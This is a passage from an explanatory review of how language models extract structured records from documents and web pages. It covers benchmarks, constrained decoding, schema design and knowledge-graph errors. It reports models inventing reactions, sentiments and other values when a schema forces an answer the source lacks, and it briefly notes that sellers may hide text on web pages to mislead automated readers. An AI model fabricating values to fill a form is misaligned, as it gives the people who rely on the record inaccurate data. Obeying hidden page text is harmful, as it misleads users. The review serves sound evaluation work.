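| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 93.1% | 84.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% |

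Each score in the last column is an average over only 20 documents, three of which are artificially degraded copies, so small differences between these scores mean little. But the scores of the last three systems fall too far for chance to explain. All three read the document and write the record in one step.

On long documents, 83.7% of the values Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct (precision), but it returned only 26.5% of the values it should have (recall). In this benchmark, a missing row is the only error that lowers recall without also lowering precision, so the model's main error was leaving out rows, even though it was instructed to list every one.

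The effect is strongest in tables of more than a thousand rows. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.5% on these, Qwen3.6 scored 1.3%, and no model that answered in one step reached 10%. The largest table has 26,725 rows. The correct record for another document, a 114-page list of creditors, contains 86,242 values, far more than a model could fit into one ordinary answer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing rows to context limits, which cap how much text a model can handle at once. They didn't test this separately, and a model might also end a list before reaching its limit. In either case, how much a model has to write seems to matter more than how much it has to read. On documents with a median of 25 pages but only 35 requested values, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9%, the same as on short documents. This agrees with what Ferguson and colleagues found for loan contracts.

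Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can avoid the limit by writing a short program that copies the rows of a regular table into a file, so the model doesn't have to write out each row itself. Claude Code scored 87.8% on the largest tables and Codex 78.9%. The method is less reliable when the layout is irregular or the page has no machine-readable text.

A shortened list is an especially difficult error for software that relies on the record. If Mrs Hale's hospital file listed many past drug reactions and the model stopped before penicillin, the output would be valid and every entry correct, with no null to show the pharmacy that something was missing.

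Some of this benchmark's reference answers are also less reliable than others. People checked every field of 169 government forms, and the values in artificial lists were known in advance. But for other real documents, a value became the reference answer if several extraction systems agreed on it, and annotators looked mainly at disagreements that two coding agents couldn't settle. If all the systems made the same mistake, a tested model gained a point for repeating it. Scores on those documents are therefore probably somewhat too high, but this could not explain a fall from 87.9% to 27.9%.

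### Scans and handwriting

Bad scans and handwriting appear to greatly reduce some systems' accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 71.1% on scanned pages and 74.2% on documents with handwriting, and Claude Code's scores were within about three points of these. Codex scored over 93% on both, and Qwen3.6 scored about 92%.

Much of this gap may come from factors other than how well the systems read. Gemini returned nothing for the 35 documents with very wide schemas, which are all government forms, many of them scans. If all 35 are among the benchmark's 134 scanned documents, Gemini could not have scored more than 74% on scans, however well it read the rest. Similarly, Gemini and Claude Code both scored zero on 13 oil-and-gas forms with officials' annotations. If those are among the 55 handwritten documents, neither system could have scored more than 76% on handwriting. Zhang and colleagues label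 scan quality and schema size separately, but that doesn't remove the overlap between them.

Codex and Qwen3.6 completed all the wide-schema forms, so their scores are a better measure of how hard scans and handwriting are. Both did about as well on them as on the whole collection, or better, which suggests that ordinary scans are now a modest problem for good systems.

Rotated or skewed pages without machine-readable text are harder for some models. Codex dropped to 81.0% on documents that the researchers had deliberately degraded. In a bankruptcy list of 250 parties, it removed the spaces from names and addresses and corrupted email addresses. A person can easily see such errors, but Lift 9B, a small open model, changed "dor@" to "dori@" in an email address from the same list, and the altered address looks as plausible as the original.

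### The same model in different software

Scores on these benchmarks depend a lot on the software around the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked Anthropic's top model, Opus 4.8, for each record in a single answer, it scored 30.1%, no better than the company's cheapest model. It scored 87.1% in Claude Code, which let it inspect files and run programs. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.5, which scored 88.7% in a single answer and 93.6% in Codex.

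A document scores zero if the system returns nothing for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for 43 of the 370 documents, so its overall score of 79.8% corresponds to an average of about 90% on the documents it completed. By the same calculation, Claude Code's overall score of 87.1% corresponds to about 96%. The completed documents were probably easier, so neither average predicts performance on the rest. The averages still matter to a designer, because software can detect a missing result and send the document to a person, while a wrong dose in a completed record may go unnoticed.

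The newest models in these five benchmarks date from mid-2026. Later models may well do better, particularly on tasks that failed because of a limit on file size, schema size or output length, since a provider can raise these limits without improving the model's reading accuracy.

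## Why do models fill in fields that the source leaves blank?

Letters and reports often lack information for some of a schema's fields. A model may invent a value for such a field because the schema doesn't allow null, or even when it does. Experiments have found both problems, and a better schema reliably fixes only the first.

### How software forces an answer to fit the schema

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software uses these probabilities to pick the next one. Constrained decoding limits what the software can pick. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, call it the dominant technology for enforcing structured output. Most of these tools take a schema written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for fields and their types, and work as follows:

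1. Before the model starts writing, the software turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for telling valid strings from invalid ones.
2. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token.

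Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. If the model assigns probability p(s) to token s, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, then the new probability is:

p_C(s) = p(s) / Z if the grammar allows s, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the pharmacy's schema has a required field for allergy status with three options: "none", "penicillin" and "other". In JSON Schema, "required" means that the field must appear, and null is legal only if the field's type includes it. The consultant's letter about Mrs Hale doesn't mention allergies. Suppose also that the model writes both "none" and "not stated" in two pieces, each starting with "no". With invented probabilities, masking has this effect:

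| Answer | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| not stated | 90% | 0% |
| none | 7% | 97% |
| other | 2% | 2% |
| penicillin | 1% | 1% |

The grammar allows the piece "no" because "none" begins with it, so the software picks it 97% of the time. The grammar then forbids the rest of "not stated" and allows only the rest of "none". The model was about to give the correct answer, "not stated", but the output is now that Mrs Hale has no allergies. Real models split words differently, but this can happen wherever a forbidden answer and a permitted one begin the same way.

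Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this kind of masking myopic because it checks each token without looking ahead. Choosing among complete valid answers in proportion to their original probabilities would give "none" 70% of the time instead of 97%. Doing that exactly takes too much computation, so researchers use approximations. But better sampling wouldn't help Mrs Hale, because all three options include information that isn't in the letter. The finished record also doesn't show that the model gave "not stated" a 90% probability.

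### The PhantomFill experiment

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when the source doesn't contain the answer to a question. Usman, an independent researcher, showed thirteen models 40 social-media posts with the number of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, then asked how people had reacted.

Each model got the same question in three formats. The first called for a few sentences of prose. The second was JSON in which every field allowed an escape value, an explicit way to give no answer (here, null or "insufficient_evidence"). The third was JSON with no escape value and with required fields, including a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. A program scored the JSON, and a language model judged the prose.

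| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40 times) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

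The percentages are the share of trials in which the model invented a reaction. GPT-5.5 invented one in 1 of 40 prose answers, never when it had an escape value, and every time when the fields were required. These runs asked for JSON but didn't enforce it with masking, so GPT-5.5 could still have refused or entered null.

Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in 100% of their answers when the fields were required. Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. The evidence for this is strong for GPT-5.5, since only the format changed, but weaker for most of the others. Eight of those ten models had already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, and Sonnet did so slightly more often in prose than in JSON. These models seem to have a more basic problem with the question, which a different schema wouldn't solve.

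The escape value did little for the nine open models, which still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman then ran five of them with real constrained decoding, so that they couldn't refuse in prose. The grammar included the escape value, but all five still invented a reaction every time. In about 200 trials, they never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but used it twelve times for how controversial the post was. Usman takes this to mean that the models avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean not giving an answer. The evidence for that is thin, because one model, Qwen2.5 7B, produced nine of the twelve cases and three of the five models never used the escape value.

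Telling the models not to infer sentiment didn't reliably help either. In an earlier version of the task, where the models wrote prose, this instruction cut the rate of invented reactions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested, including GPT-5.5. The rate for Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, fell from 100% to zero because it entered null everywhere. Each model had only ten trials, but a team that has tested such an instruction in a chat window should test it again with its schema.

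### Refusals, closed lists and free text

The three Claude models behaved very differently, and their size doesn't explain the difference. Haiku, the smallest, always refused to fill in the required fields and explained why in prose. Sonnet filled them in 90% of the time, and Opus mostly refused. Usman attributes the difference to training, which is plausible, but he had no access to information about how Anthropic trained the models.

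Refusing to fill in a record avoids inventing facts, but it breaks the required format. Software that requires JSON treats an explanation in prose as a failed request and may retry until it gets a record. On the social-media posts, only GPT-5.5 with an escape value avoided both invented content and broken output.

Usman repeated the test with 20 customer-support tickets whose calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again went from 0% in prose and 0% with an escape value to 100% with required fields, but the three fields gave very different results:

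| Required field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | closed list of options | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

In the free-text field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. Closed lists are popular because they keep data tidy and prevent misspellings, but the one used here had no option for missing information. As a result, the model reported that the customer was "frustrated", apparently because the ticket was marked high priority and the customer had called before.

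Software that reads the record may also mistake free text for a real value, storing "no quote available" as the customer's words or "not mentioned" as the name of a drug. Null is safer, as long as the software treats it as unknown.

None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers in any format, not even Sonnet, which had invented reactions to the posts in 90% of trials. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose. Opus returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still breaks the schema, but software can read it and pass the ticket to a person. When the tickets came with a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so they don't refuse such forms in general.

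### How far the result carries

PhantomFill is the work of one researcher, Usman, and no independent team appears to have repeated it yet. With 40 trials, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%, so sampling error can't explain GPT-5.5's rise from 2% to 100%. Usman ran the closed models through the companies' command-line programs, which may add hidden instructions. He argues that these would make the effect look smaller, but they might also make it look larger, since a program built for coding could push a model to complete any form it gets.

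A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to ordinary extraction. All the inputs are artificial and in English, and they cover only two subjects. Asking for the mood of a crowd also invites a guess in a way that asking for an invoice number doesn't. Usman expects medical records to behave the same way but hasn't tested them, and Sonnet's results show how much the subject can matter.

In Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues' sensor study, GPT-4o filled in only about 4.5% of the blanks in a table that allowed blank entries. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but the 100% rate is probably close to a worst case, where the source has no answer and the schema requires one.

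### What happened when providers enforced the schema

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer structured-output modes that use constrained decoding and are supposed to guarantee valid output. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 of their extractions using these modes, the share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%.

Most of this fall in valid records came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. When that schema was only part of the prompt, it had produced 26 valid records out of 42. Without the résumés, the number of valid records fell only from 81 to 77 out of 168. Providers support only part of JSON Schema and may reject schemas that are very large or deeply nested. Anthropic's models produced valid records only for the sports results, and no model produced one for the company filings.

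Ferguson and colleagues also conclude that the modes can make the extracted values less accurate. GPT-5's pass rate on loan contracts fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, and they suggest that following the grammar may draw attention away from the document. However, invalid output scores zero, so producing it for two of the ten contracts would be enough to explain the drop.

On research papers, however, which have long reference lists, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, and GPT-5's rose from zero to 32.3%. Across contracts, papers and sports results combined, the pass rate for the four OpenAI and Google models rose from 46% to 51%. So the modes seem useful for some long records, if the company accepts the schema.

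*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark in which models fill in schemas from images, compared the two methods in a larger test of about 1,200 examples whose schemas both OpenAI and Google support. All six models got fewer fields right in structured-output mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. But the scoring ignores extra fields, so it wouldn't detect a value that a model invented for a field missing from the reference answer.

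### Does a strict format make models less accurate?

Tam and colleagues started this debate in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which found that models reason worse when they have to answer in a strict format. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the reported loss at 10% to 30% and explains that a format may force a model to fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning. dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied to the 2024 paper that its comparison between constrained and unconstrained runs was unfair.

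Later studies mostly attribute the loss of accuracy to the prompt rather than the masking. Lee and colleagues gave six open models questions in maths, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while masking accounted for only 1.6 points. Most of the loss disappeared when the models first answered freely and a second request put the answer into the format. Three of the four closed models in the study lost little or nothing when they were only asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly argues that the same way of structuring reasoning can be harmless for a strong model and very harmful for a weak one. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

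Masking can still greatly reduce accuracy in particular cases. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer maths questions in XML, another structured format, its accuracy fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". An older model did well on the same prompt, so the problem was probably specific to GPT-5.4 nano's training.

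In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a proof that masking can't reduce accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same, and the schema permits the correct answer. Write y* for the correct answer and Z₁ to Z_T for the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step on the way to it. Masking changes the probability of the correct answer to:

P_C(y*) = P(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(y*)

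Each Z is at most one, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability. In experiments with open models, masking generally maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format were the same. Restricting the answer to plausible values, such as a whole number between 0 and 999 for a competition problem, helped most.

The proof does not support the pharmacy's three-option field, because that schema excludes the correct answer. No model, however good, can fill it in correctly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this exception, and in their tests of format alone they let the answer field hold any text.

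These studies mostly use multi-step reasoning puzzles, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction. Asking for JSON probably does little to reduce a model's accuracy when it copies an eGFR from a letter. For blank fields, it matters much more whether the schema allows a true answer.

### Noticing what isn't there

Even when a model can return null, it still has to detect that the document doesn't give the value. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of this problem, which a short ordinary program could solve perfectly. They gave 14 models an original text (a poem, a number sequence or a set of changes to computer code) and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing.

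When the researchers removed lines, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. But when they inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the different parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line", and Claude's average score without extended reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. The result supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look.

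This evidence applies only indirectly to extraction. These models, which date from 2025 or earlier, could compare two versions of a text, whereas a model reading the consultant's letter has no complete version to check against. It has to infer from the whole letter that allergies aren't mentioned. If attention is the problem, an empty box labelled "Allergies" on a printed form should be easier to handle than a letter that doesn't mention them, but Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

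Asking about one fact at a time may help a model notice that a fact is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, researchers deleted an important examination finding from a clinical note. A model judging the whole note passed it, while checking each fact separately caught the omission. But when the note's conclusion still mentioned the finding, the separate check also missed the omission.

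### What schema design can repair

The simplest fix is to give every field an option for when the source has no clear answer, especially required fields with a closed list of options. Mrs Hale's allergy field needs at least "not stated" as well as "none". With a third option for unclear statements, the model would not have to turn "possible reaction to antibiotics as a child" into a yes or no.

If a field needs reasoning, the schema can put a reasoning field before the answer, or the model can reason in prose first and fill in the record in a second step. Designers should also check that the provider accepts the schema, and may have to split a large one into smaller ones.

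None of this makes a model use the escape value. Usman suggests a tool that flags required closed lists without one. The tool would have missed six open models whose rate of invention reached 100% even when the schema included the escape value, although Usman claims it would have caught every case in his paper where the rate was that high. The only real remedies for such models are switching to a different model, further training or a separate check of the output.

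An escape value such as null can also cause omissions, because a model may return it even when the document states the fact. A team therefore needs to test its model and schema both on documents that state the value and on documents with the value removed. Good results on both sets would still apply only to the documents tested. Keeping the error rate on new documents below a set limit requires statistical methods that a schema doesn't provide.

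## What makes web pages harder to extract from than documents?

A PDF contains the same words every time somebody opens it, but a browser builds a web page's text when someone visits. That text can depend on the date, the visitor's location and what the visitor clicks. Extraction can therefore go wrong before the language model reads anything, and a person who checks a value later may see different text.

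### From address to model input

A page usually reaches the model in three steps:

1. Software requests the address, and the server returns HTML, which is text with tags marking headings, links and other elements.
2. An automated browser runs the page's scripts, which often load the prices or listings, and builds a tree of elements called the DOM. Some content appears only after a click or a search.
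3. Software shortens the tree to something that the model can read.

The first two steps can fail without anyone noticing. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) presents 93,695 real extractions by users of an open-source tool. In some of them, the model had received an error page, a bot check or a warning that the page needs JavaScript. The paper lists these inputs among the causes of the 3.5% of responses that broke their schema, but a well-formed record based on an error page would pass the schema check. A quarter of the inputs contained 790 bytes or less, roughly 130 words, which suggests that nearly empty inputs may be common, although some pages are simply short.

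The third step is hard to avoid because HTML is so long. *NEXT-EVAL* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2025) removed the attributes (the labels inside tags, such as class names) from 164 real pages, which still averaged 86,084 tokens each. The full HTML was often more than ten times as long.

Common tools can discard much of a page's structure in this step. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) describes two cases in large collections of web text for training language models. C4's filter kept only lines that ended in punctuation, which removed every heading. The makers of FineWeb ran a popular extraction tool in its default mode, which outputs plain text. An extraction pipeline with the same settings would lose the same structure.

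### How a price loses its product

Suppose the pharmacy's purchasing software reads a supplier's page with two blood-pressure monitors on it. In this constructed example, each price stands above the product's name:

```
<div class="item">
  <span class="was">£40</span>
  <span class="now">£30</span>
  <h3>Monitor A</h3>
</div>
<div class="item">
  <span class="now">£55</span>
  <h3>Monitor B</h3>
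</div>
```

On screen, each monitor has its own box and a line runs through the £40, so a buyer can see that Monitor A costs £30. The model may receive one of these instead:

| Reduction | What the model receives | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | £40, £30, Monitor A, £55, Monitor B | may give Monitor A the £55 that follows it |
| Markdown | the same, with the names as headings | the same error, and more likely |
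| Tree without attributes | (£40, £30, Monitor A), (£55, Monitor B) | may take £40 as the current price of Monitor A |
| Only lines ending in punctuation | nothing | may invent both products |

Markdown, a light notation for headings, lists and links, is popular because it is short and keeps some structure. But it makes this example worse, because a heading normally introduces the text below it, so £55 appears to belong to Monitor A. The tree without attributes keeps each price with its product but loses the words "was" and "now". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing attributes can discard such cues.

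Newer pipelines try to reduce the page more selectively. In *AICC* (2025), a model picks out the main content, and software labels each piece by type, such as title, paragraph or table, before converting it to Markdown. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) cuts the page into numbered blocks, asks a model which ones are relevant to the query, and then tries to restore the lost parts of the tree. These methods remove menus and advertisements, but if the model selects the block with a product's name and leaves out the one with its price, no later step can recover the price.

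### Testing the input format

Kim and colleagues at the company Wordbricks compared three ways of reducing web pages, using their set of 164 pages containing 12,278 records such as product listings and job adverts. They asked a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to group the pieces of text on each page into records.

| Input | Average tokens | F1 | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of addresses and texts | 116,698 | 95.7% | 3% |
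| Nested JSON | 34,107 | 40.5% | 60% |
| HTML without attributes | 86,084 | 10.1% | 91% |

The differences are huge, but they concern XPaths, which the model returned in this test instead of values. An XPath is an address in the tree, such as `/html/body/div[1]/span[2]` for the second `span` in the first `div`. The "hallucination rate" is the share of pages on which at least one predicted record contained no XPath, so a rate of 91% for HTML doesn't mean that the model invented prices on 91% of pages.

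The comparison also favored the flat list, which gives the address beside each piece of text, so the model only had to copy addresses and group them. With the other two formats, it had to work out each address by counting elements, which language models do badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a flat list would produce more accurate prices, but it does indicate that a good model can usually match prices to products if the input preserves the structure. Precision was 99.4% and recall 93.9%, so the remaining errors were mostly omissions.

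### How often are the values wrong?

Brach and colleagues offer more direct evidence about whether extracted values are correct. Three of them checked 100 records that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had extracted from pages in Markdown. Every record fitted its schema, but the three reviewers changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%), removed 44 and added 23. The true error rate is probably lower than 31.7%, because they also had to replace correct paraphrases with the page's own wording.

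Larger models choose the right fields almost every time. On these records, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 98.6% for field names, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 94.0%. They scored only 0.595 and 0.499 for values, but that metric gives partial credit for similar wording, so the scores aren't the share of values that were correct. GPT-5-nano scored higher on values, at 0.640, probably because the annotators started from its drafts. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), a study of product attributes such as brand and colour, concludes that the scoring method affects results more than the choice of model or prompt.

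Comparing two models avoids relying on imperfect reference answers, but it can't establish which model is right. When GPT-5-nano repeated many of the original extractions, about 14% of the fields that both records contained had values that differed in substance, such as a different number, date or name. Another 22% or so had a value in only one record. A language model classified the differences in substance, and nobody checked its judgments. GPT-5-nano also read long pages in pieces, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

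Small models also still have trouble with the output format. The best model in *news-crawler-LM* (2026), trained to convert the HTML of news pages into JSON, produced valid output only 64.4% of the time. Its F1 was 78.6% on valid outputs and 59.5% on all outputs.

### Reading each page or writing a program

Instead of reading every page, a model can study one and write a short program that extracts the same fields from all similar pages. Engineers call such a program a wrapper, and they wrote wrappers by hand long before language models existed. Its core is an instruction for finding the right element. Here is what three plausible instructions return on the supplier's page:

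| Instruction | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| first `span` in each `div` | £40, the old price | £55 |
| second `span` in each `div` | £30 | nothing |
| `span` with the class "now" | £30 | £55 |

Only the last one is right for both products, and a model couldn't have written it without seeing the tree's attributes. It would stop working if the supplier's web designer renamed the class to "price".

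*XPath Agent* (2025) describes one way to improve such instructions. Its prompt forbids the model to use the exact value on the page, since an instruction that searches for "£30" would fail on products with other prices. Software then runs the instruction and reports whether the result has missing or extra text, and the model revises the instruction. According to the survey *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (2025), another system, Evaporate-Code+, starts by having models write several candidate programs.

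A program that only copies text can't return a price that isn't on the page, but it can copy the wrong price on thousands of pages. Whether a spot check finds such errors depends on how common they are. If a model reading the pages directly gets the price wrong on a random 2% of them, a pharmacist who checks ten pages has only an 18% chance of seeing an error. If a program always copies the old price and 30% of the products are discounted, the same check has a 97% chance of finding an error, and correcting one line of the program fixes them all. If only 2% of the products are discounted, the program's errors are as hard to find as the model's, even though the price of every discounted product is wrong. The model's errors aren't completely random, though, since a confusing layout may cause the same error on many pages.

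*WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 200 tasks across 50 live company websites, such as listing all open jobs. Most of the researchers work for Bardeen, which sells web-automation software and built the best-performing system. Bardeen's agent worked through the first item of a list, and software then turned the recorded steps into a program that looped over the rest. Two other agents, Wilbur and Agent-E, went page by page, and Perplexity's Sonar answered from a search index.

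| System | Precision | Recall | Cost per correct row |
|---|---|---|---|
| BardeenAgent (program) | 72.5% | 66.2% | 1.07 cents |
| Wilbur (page by page) | 82.0% | 30.5% | 4.55 cents |
| Agent-E (page by page) | 44.3% | 12.1% | 3.21 cents |
| Sonar (search index) | 19.6% | 3.3% | not reported |

The program found more than twice as many rows as Wilbur but also returned more wrong ones. Some of its instructions were too general and picked up promotions or links to related posts. When it failed to set a filter on a jobs page, it returned jobs from every department. Wilbur and Agent-E often stopped too early. Agent-E also couldn't extract links, because its shortened version of the page left them out. All of these scores are generous, because a row counted as correct if a single column matched.

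These agents ran mainly on GPT-4 Turbo and similar models, so agents on current models would probably do better. Programs' advantage on long lists is likely to last longer, since newer coding agents had the same advantage on the longest tables in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. In *LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), direct extraction also took much longer and was much less accurate when a query asked for many values.

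### Live pages and new layouts

Earlier test sets such as SWDE (2011) and WebSRC (2021) consist of saved pages. Yang and colleagues instead wrote 342 queries for 15 live websites. A model wrote XPaths from one page, and software ran them on other pages with a similar layout. The best system, which used GPT-4o, found the right region in a screenshot, then wrote the XPath from the HTML around it. Its F1 was 48.6%. Six people with computer science degrees wrote their own programs for 120 of the queries and scored 86.6%.

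Lists were much harder to extract than single values. AutoScraper, an earlier method, scored 37.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the answer was one value and 10.2% when it was a list.

Yang and colleagues tested whether scores on old web pages still apply to modern ones by fetching 100 SWDE pages again in November 2025, choosing only pages whose target values hadn't changed. The F1 of AutoScraper with GPT-4o fell from 92.7% on the old versions to 77.8% on the new ones. Precision stayed at about 99% while recall fell from 90.8% to 77.5%, so AutoScraper's programs mostly missed values instead of returning wrong ones. The model apparently wrote new programs for the new pages, so the drop measures how much harder modern pages are to handle, not how often an old program breaks when a site changes its layout.

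When a website changes its layout, a program written for the old one may return nothing, in which case software can raise an alarm because the number of empty fields jumps. The program may also return the wrong value. If the new layout puts a delivery charge where the price used to be, the program returns a plausible amount for every product and may keep doing so until somebody compares its output with the page.

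### Pages that change, repeat or mislead

Benchmarks have to work around changes in web page content. Bohra and colleagues run a hand-written program to collect fresh reference answers just before each test, while Yang and colleagues ask only about facts that are unlikely to change, such as the result of a past World Cup final. Both methods make the scoring fair, but they exclude a common error in real use, where a value has changed since the software fetched it. The pharmacy needs to store each price with the time it was fetched and decide how long to trust that price.

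Near-duplicate listings also make it hard to tell which pages describe the same product. A supplier may sell the same monitor with two sizes of cuff on pages whose addresses differ only in the last part. Bohra and colleagues ignore that part when they compare addresses, because it often contains a random tracking code. This is sensible for job adverts, but in a shop it could merge two products with different prices. If software instead treats every address as a separate product, it may count one monitor several times. When copies of a listing appear on several websites, it is also easier to credit a value to the wrong website.

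Two visitors can also get different pages from the same address. A shop may choose the currency by location, show trade prices only to customers who have logged in, or test two prices by showing each to different visitors. If the extraction software runs in another country, someone checking the price may see a different number even though the extraction was correct. Saving the page exactly as the software received it lets the checker compare the result with the same page, and Kim and colleagues stored their test pages this way.

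Finally, some authors have a reason to mislead an automated reader. A seller may want comparison software to record a lower price than buyers will pay, or may include text that the software reads but people never see. Reducing the page to plain text can make the hidden text harder to detect, because it removes the styling that hid it.

None of these benchmarks measures how often this happens. Yang and colleagues chose trusted websites whose owners had given permission, so their results apply to pages that weren't written to mislead. Someone who wants to mislead can also keep changing a page until the extraction fails, so an error rate measured on past pages may not hold for later ones.

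## What happens when extracted facts accumulate in a knowledge graph or a running state?

Many systems store the facts they extract in a knowledge graph, where programs combine them with facts from other documents, or in a running state that later steps build on. One error can then lead to many false conclusions, and it stays in place until something corrects it. The damage is limited if software extracts a wrong price, uses it for one purchase and then deletes it.

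### From a sentence to a graph

Suppose a hospital letter contains two sentences: "Mrs Hale came with her daughter Ruth. She has stopped taking codeine because it made her dizzy." Turning them into triples involves four steps, although a language model may do several of them at once:

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the entities | Mrs Hale, Ruth, codeine, dizziness | overlooks the dizziness, so the graph has no side effect |
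| Resolve the mentions | "she" is Mrs Hale | takes "she" to be Ruth, the last person named |
| Choose a relation and its direction | (codeine, caused, dizziness) | (dizziness, caused, codeine), or (codeine, treats, dizziness) |
| Link to existing nodes | the Mrs Hale who wrote to the pharmacy last year | a different patient called Mrs Hale |

References to earlier text are a particular problem in scientific papers, where a phrase such as "this association" may refer to a finding several sentences back. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, told models to replace such phrases with what they refer to, in one case the association between television viewing at 12 months and cognitive skills at four and a half years. Without the replacement, the graph would contain a node called "this association", which is useless outside the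 original paragraph.

Real graphs also contain reversed or misused relations. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a graph that Qwen3-32B, an open model, built from medical abstracts. One triple lists stroke as the cause of a paradoxical embolism, a clot that crosses from the veins into the arteries, when the clot actually causes the stroke. Another is (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area). In the medical vocabulary the model had to use, a finding site is a part of the body, but the model apparently applied the everyday meaning of "site".

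### One false merge

Errors in linking can do more damage than the others, because they affect facts that the software had already stored correctly. Suppose the pharmacy has two patients whose letters call them "Mrs M. Hale". Margaret is 71 and Mary is 34. The graph holds six triples about them, all true:

- (Margaret, allergic to, penicillins), (Margaret, takes, ramipril), (Margaret, has, inherited kidney disease)
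- (Mary, tolerated, amoxicillin), (Mary, is, pregnant), (Mary, mother of, Tom)

Now the software decides that the two women are the same person and merges their nodes. The pharmacy's rules, which are reasonable enough, then combine Margaret's facts with Mary's:

| Rule | False conclusion |
|---|---|
| If a patient has since tolerated a penicillin, query the recorded allergy | Margaret's penicillin allergy is probably out of date |
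| Ramipril can harm an unborn child | Margaret should stop taking ramipril |
| A parent's inherited disease is a risk for the child | Tom may develop Margaret's kidney disease |

The first conclusion could lead the pharmacy to give Margaret amoxicillin, and the last is about a child whose own record nobody has changed. In general, merging a node that has m triples with one that has n creates m × n pairs of facts that mix two people. That is nine pairs here, but 1,600 for two patients with 40 triples each.

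An auditor would find the error only by checking whether all the triples on a node concern the same person. Comparing each triple with its source letter would not reveal it, because each letter does support its triple about "Mrs M. Hale".

As with near-duplicate product pages, stricter matching prevents some false merges but leaves more duplicates. If the graph has two nodes for Margaret, with her allergy on one and a new amoxicillin prescription on the other, no rule connects the two facts and the pharmacist gets no warning. A matching date of birth and patient number are usually enough to merge two patient nodes, but a shared name isn't. Nodes for general concepts have no such identifiers, so a model has to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing.

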